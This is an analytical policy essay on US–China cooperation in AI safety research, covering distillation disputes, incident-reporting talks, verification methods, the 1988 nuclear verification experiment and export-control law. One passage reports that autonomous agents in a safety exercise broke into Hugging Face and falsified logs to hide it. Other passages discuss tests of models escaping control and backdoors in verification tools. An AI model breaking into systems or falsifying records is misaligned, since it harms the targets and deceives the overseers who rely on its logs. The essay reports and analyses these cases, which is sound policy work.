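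The critics' most concrete complaint is about distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In a memo before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

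On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent and He still met twelve days later.

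The risk of leaks through distillation is a poor argument against joint safety research. Anyone who can query a model that a company sells or gives away can try to copy it this way, so cancelling joint papers would not stop the copying. Kimmel accepts many of the critics' complaints but argues that disputes over trade and technology should stay in economic channels, which leaves room for cooperation on threats that both countries face.

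The critics' argument about promises is stronger. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. The phrase "Chinese government awareness" raises the same difficulty. A promise to use shared safety research only for civilian purposes would be even harder to check, since an army could apply a published method without copying anything.

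Critics also say that China gains by prolonging talks while nothing changes. Kimmel grants that each government may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or padding a thin list of summit results. The seventh item on the September list could be an example, though it at least promised another meeting.

### Chinese views

Chinese analysts who favour cooperation usually ask for less than Americans fear. Liu Chong, for example, argues that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without sharing core technology. This is an argument for coordination, and it applies much better to reporting incidents or agreeing on definitions than to research on making models reliable.

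Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the notification system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only that they recognise their shared vulnerabilities. George Chen, of the American advisory firm The Asia Group, said in the same article that substance would come only after trust. In Horowitz and Scharre's proposal, the shared work itself builds trust. The events of 2026 seem to fit Sun's view best, since the governments agreed on a channel while accusing each other of theft and smears.

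Sun also wants regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Zhou Bo, the retired officer who called for confidence-building measures in 2020 and now works at the same centre, wants clear conditions for when each side should contact the other. China Daily is a state newspaper, and scholars seldom contradict their government in it, so their agreement is better evidence of government policy than of the range of Chinese opinion.

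The Chinese government objects less to AI safety work than to the measures Americans attach to it. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing the development of the most advanced models until safety research caught up. He also called for blocking chip sales to China and preventing distillation. Asked about the essay, China's foreign ministry said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global governance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that when a safety proposal also protects the American lead, Beijing will probably weigh both effects. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators argued that Trump had sought the September talks because he feared China was winning.

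Each government finds it easier to discuss limits from a position of strength. Kimmel argues that China is reluctant to accept the openness that arms control requires while it is behind, and is building up its nuclear forces rather than negotiating from weakness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve discussions. That lead has been shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15 per cent behind the American ones on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October. As the gap closes, Beijing may become more willing to discuss limits and Washington less willing.

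### Whether the scientists influenced the talks

There is little direct evidence that contacts between scientists shaped what the governments agreed. The nuclear statement is the most plausible example, because Track II experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before 2024. But American officials did not need scientists to suggest human control, which the United States had already adopted as policy in 2022. The two governments also set up an official working group on the subject in 2024. It is not known whether the earlier conversations made Chinese officials more comfortable with the idea.

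Ideas from the scientists' talks do seem to have spread. A Chinese standards committee's latest AI safety framework warns of models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or escape a test environment. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had named some of the same dangers. But researchers in both countries had also published extensively on these dangers, so the committee could have taken them from the literature instead.

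*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, connects the scientists' talks to the governments' more directly. It draws on conversations with leading Track II participants, a former OpenAI engineer and people close to the Chinese negotiators. It sets out three subjects for November: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. The first two are partly technical, and the scientists' red lines had attempted to define a serious loss of control. The commentary shows that the unofficial experts were talking to people who followed the negotiations, but not that the negotiators took their advice.

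A simpler explanation for the incident channel is that officials were reacting to events. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside their tests that summer, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. If such agents broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing could not easily tell an accident from an attack, a problem a Treasury secretary can understand without a scientist's help.

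Trade officials ran the talks, and as far as the public record shows, they also had few scientists with them. In September, Kimmel was still urging governments to bring in experts from laboratories and universities. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing too. Chan told the Brookings audience that the official dialogue mattered, however limited it was at first, because unofficial enthusiasm in China counts for little without the leadership's approval.

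The incident channel might change this if the governments staff it properly. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. Those staff would have to explain to their foreign counterparts what a model had done and how they knew.

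## Choosing topics for joint research that give less away

Officials who let their scientists work with a rival's must decide what they may study. American officials did this for the laboratory exchanges with China in the 1990s, and Horowitz and Scharre suggested similar limits for AI without naming suitable topics. Bucknall and colleagues have since compared four areas of AI safety research by how much each might give away to a rival. They concluded that methods for checking claims about AI systems and the writing of common procedures suit rivals better than the other two areas.

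### Four risks in four areas

Joint safety research risks advancing the best AI systems everywhere, or helping one rival more than the other. Bucknall and colleagues add two more risks. Partners might have to reveal secrets about something other than AI, since estimating what an AI hacker could do to a country's computer networks requires knowing a good deal about those networks. A partner could also use the project for sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way around a system's protections) in jointly written software.

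| Area | What partners might work on | Advances the best AI | Helps one rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about an AI system or data centre | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, incident-reporting standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
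| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols have the lowest ratings because the partners mostly write down what both already know. A shared definition of an AI incident, for instance, reveals nothing about anyone's models. Detailed procedures for national security work would reveal more, so the partners would have to leave those out. Governments also use standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies and officials pushed through an international body and China then enforced on foreign companies, though they consider such cases exceptional.

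Verification research gives away almost as little, because a method for checking a claim about a system does not usually improve the system. The exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. It can uncover properties that the system's developers did not know about.

Infrastructure is riskier because computers and software bought for safety research can also be used for other research. On a shared system, however, each partner is more likely to notice what the other is doing. General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals little about the country that developed it. Evaluations carry the risks that the allied institutes met in their joint tests, since good testers know how to draw out a model's abilities. Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these risks.

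These ratings come from the researchers' reasoning, not measurement. They did not count leaks from past projects or compare similar projects on different topics. They also did not assess the benefits of each area, so a topic could score well because it matters little. Several of the "minimal" ratings assume that the partners will avoid the dangerous parts of a subject, so they apply only to well-run projects. The American laboratories learned the most about China's weapons programme through informal visits, which no list of approved topics covered.

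The ratings give little weight to the fear behind Horowitz and Scharre's objection. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment, but only as one way of advancing capability. An army may field a weapon because it now trusts the software, even if the model is no more capable than before.

### Advice from RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

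RAND prefers subjects such as risk management, incident reporting, red lines and how to run a safety institute, which amounts to a simpler rule of avoiding technical topics. It thinks the United States might gain more than it gives on some of these subjects. By January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it. RAND accepts that its comparison with seatbelts and brakes applies to some of these subjects too.

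*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a longer list of topics for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It looks for subjects that would neither help a rival build more dangerous AI nor reveal how capable a country's AI already is. Even bland subjects can reveal capabilities. If an employee mentions that their company has begun testing whether its models can help with cyberattacks, foreign listeners may conclude that the models are close to being able to do so.

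Most of their list resembles RAND's. It includes lessons from each country's regulation, possible international institutions, and ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries. But Guest and Williams also allow some technical subjects:

- Multi-agent safety, which aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs interacted badly and did real damage to financial markets.
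- Power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from acquiring money or influence that their task does not require.
- Anomaly detection, which warns when a system behaves unusually or meets something unlike its training data.
- Tests of whether a model could escape human control, for instance by copying itself to an outside server.

The case for joint research is most persuasive for multi-agent safety, because no country can fully study on its own how its systems will behave when they meet a rival's. Making a system averse to gaining power may even make it less useful, so a rival gains little from that research. Tests of whether a model can escape human control are safer to share than tests of its weapons knowledge, since it is hard to see how a government would use an uncontrollable model against its enemies. Guest and Williams caution that the escape tests could still help someone build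 more independent AI agents.

Anomaly detection is a weaker choice. Guest and Williams consider it unlikely to spread dangerous capabilities because it is a safeguard and adds little to performance. But it also makes weapons more reliable, so it fails Horowitz and Scharre's test.

### Why rivals have reason to study verification together

Verification is the most technical of the subjects that Bucknall and colleagues favour. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines it as the ability to independently confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Western and Chinese scientists have already proposed joint work on it at one of their unofficial dialogues.

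Rivals have a reason to develop these tools together. If one country designs a tool alone, the other may suspect that it contains a hidden function, as Pakistani officials suspected American nuclear locks did. A government is more likely to accept a result, including an unwelcome one, if its own engineers helped design the method and know how it can fail.

Checking a claim also reveals less than an open-ended investigation. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular collection of text, a verifier only has to answer yes or no to that claim, which both sides have already seen. An investigator who asks what the training data contained may learn things the developer wanted to keep secret. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, applied the same principle to photography. Its members agreed on the sensors and their resolution in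 advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before it took off.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

American and Soviet scientists tried out verification together on a much more sensitive subject, underground nuclear tests. Their governments had signed the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it and still had to agree on how to measure the size of each other's explosions.

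At their Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design a joint experiment. The White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) describes two underground explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. Teams from both countries attended each explosion with their own monitoring equipment and compared the results.

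The American method, CORRTEX, estimated a bomb's yield from the speed of its shock wave, which is faster in a larger explosion. Siegfried Hecker, whose laboratory worked on the experiment, explained in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that scientists ran a coaxial cable down the hole alongside the bomb and found the speed by measuring how quickly the explosion shortened the cable. F. K. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, noted that this was more intrusive than measuring ground tremors from far away.

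Estimating yield from tremors required less access but more assumptions. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations up to 750 kilometres from the Soviet test and estimated its yield at 118 kilotons. They had to use a formula from the Nevada test site, although the rock in Kazakhstan might carry tremors differently.

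The Americans learned more than the yields of two tests. "We have never seen Soviet yields before," one of them said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, adding that the rock cores they brought home were also the first Soviet geological data they had seen. According to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), both delegations included intelligence agents, and the Soviet visitors made some of the Nevada workers tense. The two sides seem to have discussed the spying problem with each other, since a National Archives list of American papers from the project includes a memo on "intrusiveness issues" and an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" under a heading for documents given to the Soviets.

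According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison helped the governments agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Some of those contacts grew into the laboratory cooperation of the 1990s.

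This is better evidence for Horowitz and Scharre's idea than Apollo–Soyuz, because the scientists produced something their governments needed for a treaty. But the governments had already decided they wanted the treaty, and relations were improving. The Americans had also developed CORRTEX before the Soviets arrived, so the experiment was more a demonstration of existing methods than joint research. And both sides agree that a bomb's yield matters, whereas no single number describes how dangerous an AI model is.

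### Backdoors and inspectors

A rival that helps design a verification tool could build in a backdoor that lets it pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues propose that partners develop the tools in the open, publish the code and pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they find. Each government could then have its own experts examine the tool before relying on it.

The history of encryption partly supports this approach. Cryptographers from many countries tried to break the candidates in the open competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects most financial transactions. But intelligence agencies have subverted an international process for setting encryption standards, so inviting many experts does not guarantee a secure standard.

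Openness also works better for software than for chips, because a published design does not prove that a factory followed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could alter the chemical treatment of the silicon or swap one component for another, and nobody could repair the chip afterwards.

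Inspectors may see too much. Someone sent to count the chips in a data centre could also note its security systems and look for weaknesses. One answer is to build monitoring devices that work without any information about the chips they monitor. Another is to publish the design of the checking equipment and keep only the test questions secret.

### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved from general proposals to detailed designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its large data centres. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence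 agencies.

Governments could start on the human methods fairly soon, but it is uncertain how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical difficulty they identified, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

Cankaya and colleagues designed one such device, which would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all data that passes through. Anyone who later receives the data can check it against the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspecting country would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. The inspecting country could then pick records at random for a secure facility to check.

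A fairly small random sample would be enough to detect falsified records. If an operator falsifies a share p of its records, k random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of catching at least one. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of detection, however many records there are.

The device would not require either side to trust the other's chips. It would split the light in the optical fibre carrying the hashes, so that the operator could see exactly what the inspecting country received. It would also overwrite the spare fields in network traffic with random numbers that both sides had helped to generate, to stop anyone hiding messages there. The device exists only as a specification, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret computing from leaving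 the data centre undetected, but it would not stop the computing itself.

To check a record, the secure facility must rerun the computation and get the same answer. Two runs of one model can differ slightly because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A cheater could blame these differences for a false record or hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the differences are almost always predictable. Given the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was handling at once, a program on ordinary processors could reproduce, bit for bit, the calculations the model had done on several kinds of Nvidia chip.

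The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer. But the operator has to disclose its hardware and software for the check to work, and a government might consider that information sensitive. Cankaya studied models answering requests, so the result does not yet cover training.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each had kept private from the others. Special chips protected the data during the computation. Harack thinks these chips are good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against the United States or China. For state secrets he proposes a neutral data centre that both countries oversee.

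Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic than Baker's team about the timetable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they think governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years of serious effort. Five of them also worked on the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of verification.

Harack and colleagues find that verification can confirm how a data centre is running, but can do much less to show that a country has kept shared knowledge out of its weapons. They expect the risk of such military use to remain the main obstacle to agreements on sharing knowledge, even with better tools, and they consider detailed rules for AI weapons especially hard to verify. A government therefore cannot share a reliability method freely now and count on verification to catch its misuse later.

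### A method for measuring a training run

A project to confirm how much computing power a training run used shows how the four risks apply to verification. Governments might want to check this because more computing power generally produces a more capable model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training computation as a stand-in for rules on dangerous AI, because researchers do not yet know how to write those rules directly.

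Suppose a developer says it used 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer says its chips averaged 40 per cent of that. The run would have used about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors could use power meters to confirm that the chips were running, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the work was real. But if the chips averaged 50 per cent, the developer could have run another 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the declared total, without reporting them. The joint research would aim to reduce how much computation could go unreported in this way.

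This project is unlikely to advance the best AI much, and Bucknall and colleagues use measuring the computation in a training run as an example of harmless verification research. It may still help some data centre operators slightly. To narrow the gap, the scientists would have to establish how efficiently a well-run data centre can work, which would show less efficient operators that they could do better. A country with few chips would value that more than a country with many. The partners could reduce this advantage by studying only published training methods.

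Secrets are a bigger concern in research on how to check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, but mostly once governments begin using the method. During the research, both teams could work with rented chips and a public model. A real inspection could reveal the number of chips in a data centre, its power supply and details of the model. To reduce this exposure, the inspecting country might accept a yes or no answer on whether the run stayed below the limit, with the detailed records going only to a neutral facility.

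A sabotaged instrument would give false readings, as when a power meter reports too little power after receiving a hidden signal. Each country could build its own meters from the published design and place them beside the other's, much as both teams brought their own instruments in 1988. If the readings differed, both would know something was wrong, though not necessarily whose meter was at fault.

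### A shared interpretability toolkit

The same partners might instead write interpretability software, which examines how AI models work internally. It could record a model's internal activity, switch off individual parts and show which ones contribute to a deceptive answer. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate interpretability separately, but this software would fall under infrastructure, which they consider harder to share.

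The software alone would probably add little to the best AI, because researchers already have many similar tools. What researchers learn by using it could matter more. Research on induction heads helped designers find faster alternatives to the Transformer, and Guest and Williams cite one of these, Hyena, as an example of safety work that increased capability. Nobody planned that result, so the partners could not have prevented it through careful choice of topics. Faster designs could also favour the side with fewer chips.

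The partners could protect their secrets by using the toolkit only on public models. If either side adapted it to an unreleased model, the changes to the code might reveal how that model works. Sabotage could do more damage with the toolkit than in the training project, because the toolkit needs access to a model's internal numbers and a hidden instruction could copy the model and send it abroad. Publishing the code would make this harder, and each side could run the toolkit on computers with no outside connection.

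The toolkit would also help with the Chinese military writers' complaint about unexplained conclusions. A commander who could see why a targeting program chose a ship might be more willing to use it. Confirming the size of a training run would not have that effect.

In return, the toolkit could make AI safer directly, whereas measuring computing power is useful mainly if governments agree on a limit. The scientists would probably also work together more closely from day to day on the toolkit. The partners could restrict the toolkit to older public models and a single problem, such as deception, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest models, which neither side would want the other to examine.

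## Legal limits on what researchers may share

Scientists from two countries who work together must obey the laws of both. American law has traditionally placed few limits on open research and controlled the rest. In 2025 and 2026, however, the US government moved to restrict American scientists' choice of foreign partners, even for openly published work. China can hold back data, technology and scientists.

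### Open and restricted research in American law

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson studied how the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. It found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The Reagan administration drew on this finding in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

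The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Results of such work, if federally funded, should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency should classify the research, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The directive still allows restrictions that other statutes impose. Academics were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that a loophole let the administration reassert control.

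Export controls are the most important of the other restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies them to technical information as well as goods. Its rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that the researchers intend to publish, even if no journal accepts the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks the draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays it to protect a patent, but it ends if the researchers keep their results proprietary.

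Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. A conversation can count as release, and so can letting a foreign visitor inspect equipment, according to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. Export law may therefore treat a doctoral student at an American university as Chinese even though co-authorship statistics count the same student as American.

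Whether information that falls under the export rules needs a licence depends on the technology, the country and the recipient. Until 2025 hardly any knowledge about AI models was on the list of controlled technologies. But exporters often need a licence to send even ordinary items to foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List, and in March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's best-known AI institutes. BIS says that collaboration limited to fundamental research does not need an Entity List licence, so an American professor could still write a public paper with the academy's scientists. That would not cover sending them a company's unpublished code.

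### The science agreement of 2024

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed in January 1979, is the obvious legal framework for joint research. After two six-month extensions, the governments renewed it on 13 December 2024 for five years from 27 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). They also narrowed it considerably at the United States' request.

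The old U.S.-China agreement encouraged cooperation among universities and students, and in the social sciences, but the new one covers only work between the two governments. An American official quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) said it was limited to basic research of mutual benefit, such as earthquake sensor data. The State Department added that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". Lan (2024), in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, gives the same account and names AI among the excluded fields.

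The agreement's restrictions on AI research probably cover testing AI systems as well as developing them, because the White House's February 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI and names technologies for improving AI safety under that heading. Proposals must also pass a review across the American government. A project that used AI to study earthquakes might be approved, but research on AI safety almost certainly could not take place under the agreement. The agreement does not forbid such research elsewhere, so the two governments could arrange it separately, for instance through the AI Dialogue they announced in September 2026.

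AI safety research happens mostly in universities and companies, whose staff now fall outside the agreement's new protections. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a commentary on Chinese intellectual property law, argues that private researchers are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. Several of the new provisions would have suited AI researchers. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* quotes a clause against arbitrarily detaining visiting scientists or banning them from leaving the country. An annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity, partly because American officials had complained that China withheld research material, including influenza strains for vaccines. Either side can leave the agreement if the other does not comply, according to GPS Daily's *Washington,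 Beijing renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement*.

The agreement was still in force in 2026, though it had little support in Congress. In April the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an investigation, complaining that federal agencies can sign sub-agreements with China without telling the State Department. It also cited a 2017 finding by US patent officials that China had commercialised more than 400 patents linked to projects under the agreement, without a corresponding benefit to the United States. The State Department replied that it could track sub-agreements but that agencies decided which were significant enough to report, according to MeriTalk's *House Republicans Seek Review of Federal Science and Technology Agreements*. In June the committee's Republicans asked for independent reviews. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, described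 cooperation that spring as narrower but continuing, mainly in fields such as public health and disaster prevention.

### New American rules about partners

The 1985 directive controls information, and an American scientist could share unclassified research with almost anyone. Several 2026 measures instead restrict whom scientists may work with. In July the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, announced that its grants could no longer pay for work with organisations on government restriction lists, or with their employees. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would also require the leading scientists on a project to give up any post at such an organisation. NSF planned to apply the rules from the fiscal year that began in October.

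The lists include the University of Science and Technology of China and Nanjing University, according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. Scholars at listed universities told the newspaper that their work with American institutions had largely stopped after earlier listings. Global Times is state-run, but American evidence also suggests a decline. CSIS reports that joint publications have fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions over suspected theft of research and technology.

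The Pentagon keeps its own list of 130 foreign organisations, mostly Chinese, and in August it ordered 30 universities to audit their ties or risk losing federal money. By October the audits had led to more than 80 actions to end relationships, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). Virginia Tech brought forward the closure of a joint degree programme with Xidian University. It also had to explain recent papers with Shandong University, which the Pentagon added to the list only in July 2026. Virginia Tech said active collaboration had ended in 2019 and the papers came from earlier work.

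In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule, which would bar federal funds from supporting any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with a covered foreign country or organisation, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). China is the most prominent country covered. The draft is modelled on the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which bars NASA from spending on bilateral work with China but does not cover multilateral projects, as the science policy news publisher AIP points out. Taken literally, the draft could stop a federally funded American from joining a verification project with Chinese and European colleagues, however carefully its organisers had chosen the topic.

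The budget office received nearly 500,000 comments on the rule, and at least 88 per cent of a sample of 50,000 opposed it, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), which cites a Washington Post analysis. Congress then barred the office from finalising the rule before 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that in early December the office was preparing for another stopgap budget to run until 31 March. At that point it was uncertain whether Congress would renew the block.

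China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "coercing US research institutions to take sides", according to The Standard's *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026). The ministry said joint research served both countries.

### Chinese limits

Beijing has nonetheless given itself wide powers to stop such research. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and later regulations, anyone sending "important data" abroad first needs a government security assessment. CSIS reports that working with Chinese data has become harder since then. In March 2024 the internet regulator lifted its export requirements for data from academic cooperation that contains neither personal information nor important data. A list of test questions could probably leave China under this exemption. A joint study of AI incidents might also need logs of real chatbot conversations,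 which would contain personal information and could require a contract, consent or an official assessment.

China also requires licences to export technologies on a government list. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI to the list, including speech synthesis and software that recommends content to users. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with the export rules. A safety project would be much smaller than a takeover, but its Chinese members would still have to check whether their method was on the list.

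Ownership of results is another difficulty. Chinese regulations once gave improvements in imported technology to whoever made them, which conflicted with the shared ownership promised in the science agreement. China changed the regulations in 2019 after an American complaint at the World Trade Organization. According to China IPR, a loose Chinese translation in the agreement's 2024 text could let a ministry bring the old rule back. A separate regulation from 1986 requires Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about some patentable inventions. An idea that an American shares with a visiting Chinese scholar might therefore reach the Chinese state.

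Chinese scientists may also be unable to travel. People with access to state secrets need official approval to go abroad, which could affect scientists whose universities do defence work. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. A similar fear underlies the American deemed-export rule. CSIS notes that American officials had threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas, so some people who might build trust faced obstacles from both governments.

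### Publishing, talking and sharing a model

Publishing a paper is the easiest act to defend legally. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), authors who are free to publish unclassified work need no American export licence to do so, and they may send drafts to foreign co-authors and reviewers. The main risk now comes from who paid for the work and where the co-authors work, as Virginia Tech found.

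An American professor can tell a Chinese colleague about unpublished results over lunch without a licence, if the professor plans to publish them and has accepted no restrictions. An engineer at an AI company has less freedom to share, because the company usually keeps its methods secret, and secret methods fall under the export rules. The engineer would need a licence if the method was controlled for export to China, and might need one if the colleague worked for an organisation on the Entity List. The company could also sue over the loss of a trade secret.

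A professor who uses a company's confidential method is only partly covered by the exemption, which applies to what researchers produce but not to controlled information they were given to do the work. A joint university project that depends on a company's secret method for testing AI for dangerous abilities could therefore break the rules before it had any results.

Whether researchers may share a model depends on whether its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are already public. Anyone can download an open model, so a joint project on Llama or DeepSeek transfers no new weights. Unreleased weights are proprietary and fall under export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Even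 without it, a developer might need a licence, depending on who the partner is or whether the partner does military work.

The developer could keep the weights and let the partner send questions to the model. This reveals much less than sharing the weights, although a rival would collect answers for distillation in the same way. If the partner needed to run its own experiments on the developer's machines, the November 2026 US restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips might apply.

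### Whether secrecy is worth the trouble

Critics of these limits argue that the knowledge will spread anyway, because scientists publish and skilled people elsewhere make the same discoveries. The Corson panel's finding that open science was a small source of leaks compared with others supports them in part. China also turned to Russia for help with nuclear locks after Washington refused to provide it. For published work, such as Anthropic's research on induction heads, the argument is nearly decisive, because forbidding a joint paper on the same findings withholds little except tacit knowledge.

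The argument is weaker for research that companies don't publish. The 1985 directive itself warned that leaks from campuses might become a bigger problem as universities, government and industry worked more closely together. Today companies train the most advanced models and publish only some of what they learn. A rival may eventually work out the rest, but only after spending time and computing power on ideas that fail.

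RAND replied that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. If the ability of the best models, on some scale, doubles every six months, a country three months ahead has models about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as good.

The reply assumes that the rival takes as long to catch up as before. If faster AI research also let the rival rediscover a method six times as quickly, the three months would shrink to two weeks, and the advantage would again be about 1.4. RAND is right only if the leader speeds up first or has much more computing power to use the discovery. That could happen, since the leader would have the better research tools. The possibility is a good reason to protect unpublished training methods, but not to withhold an incident-reporting format or a way of measuring a training run,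 because neither of those makes the next model better.

RAND assumed in January 2025 that the United States "quite clearly" led in technical safety. Where China leads, limits on cooperation delay American researchers instead. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who studies quantum materials, told China Daily that Chinese laboratories lead the world in much of that field and that losing contact with them would harm his work. In AI, by contrast, the Americans were still ahead in late 2026, though by less than at the start of the year.

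Delay can also make AI less safe, because China may run less reliable systems during the months that Washington withholds a method for preventing dangerous failures. Americans would regret this more if the systems were used for missile warning than for drones, but when both use the same method, no American export rule can allow it for one and block it for the other.
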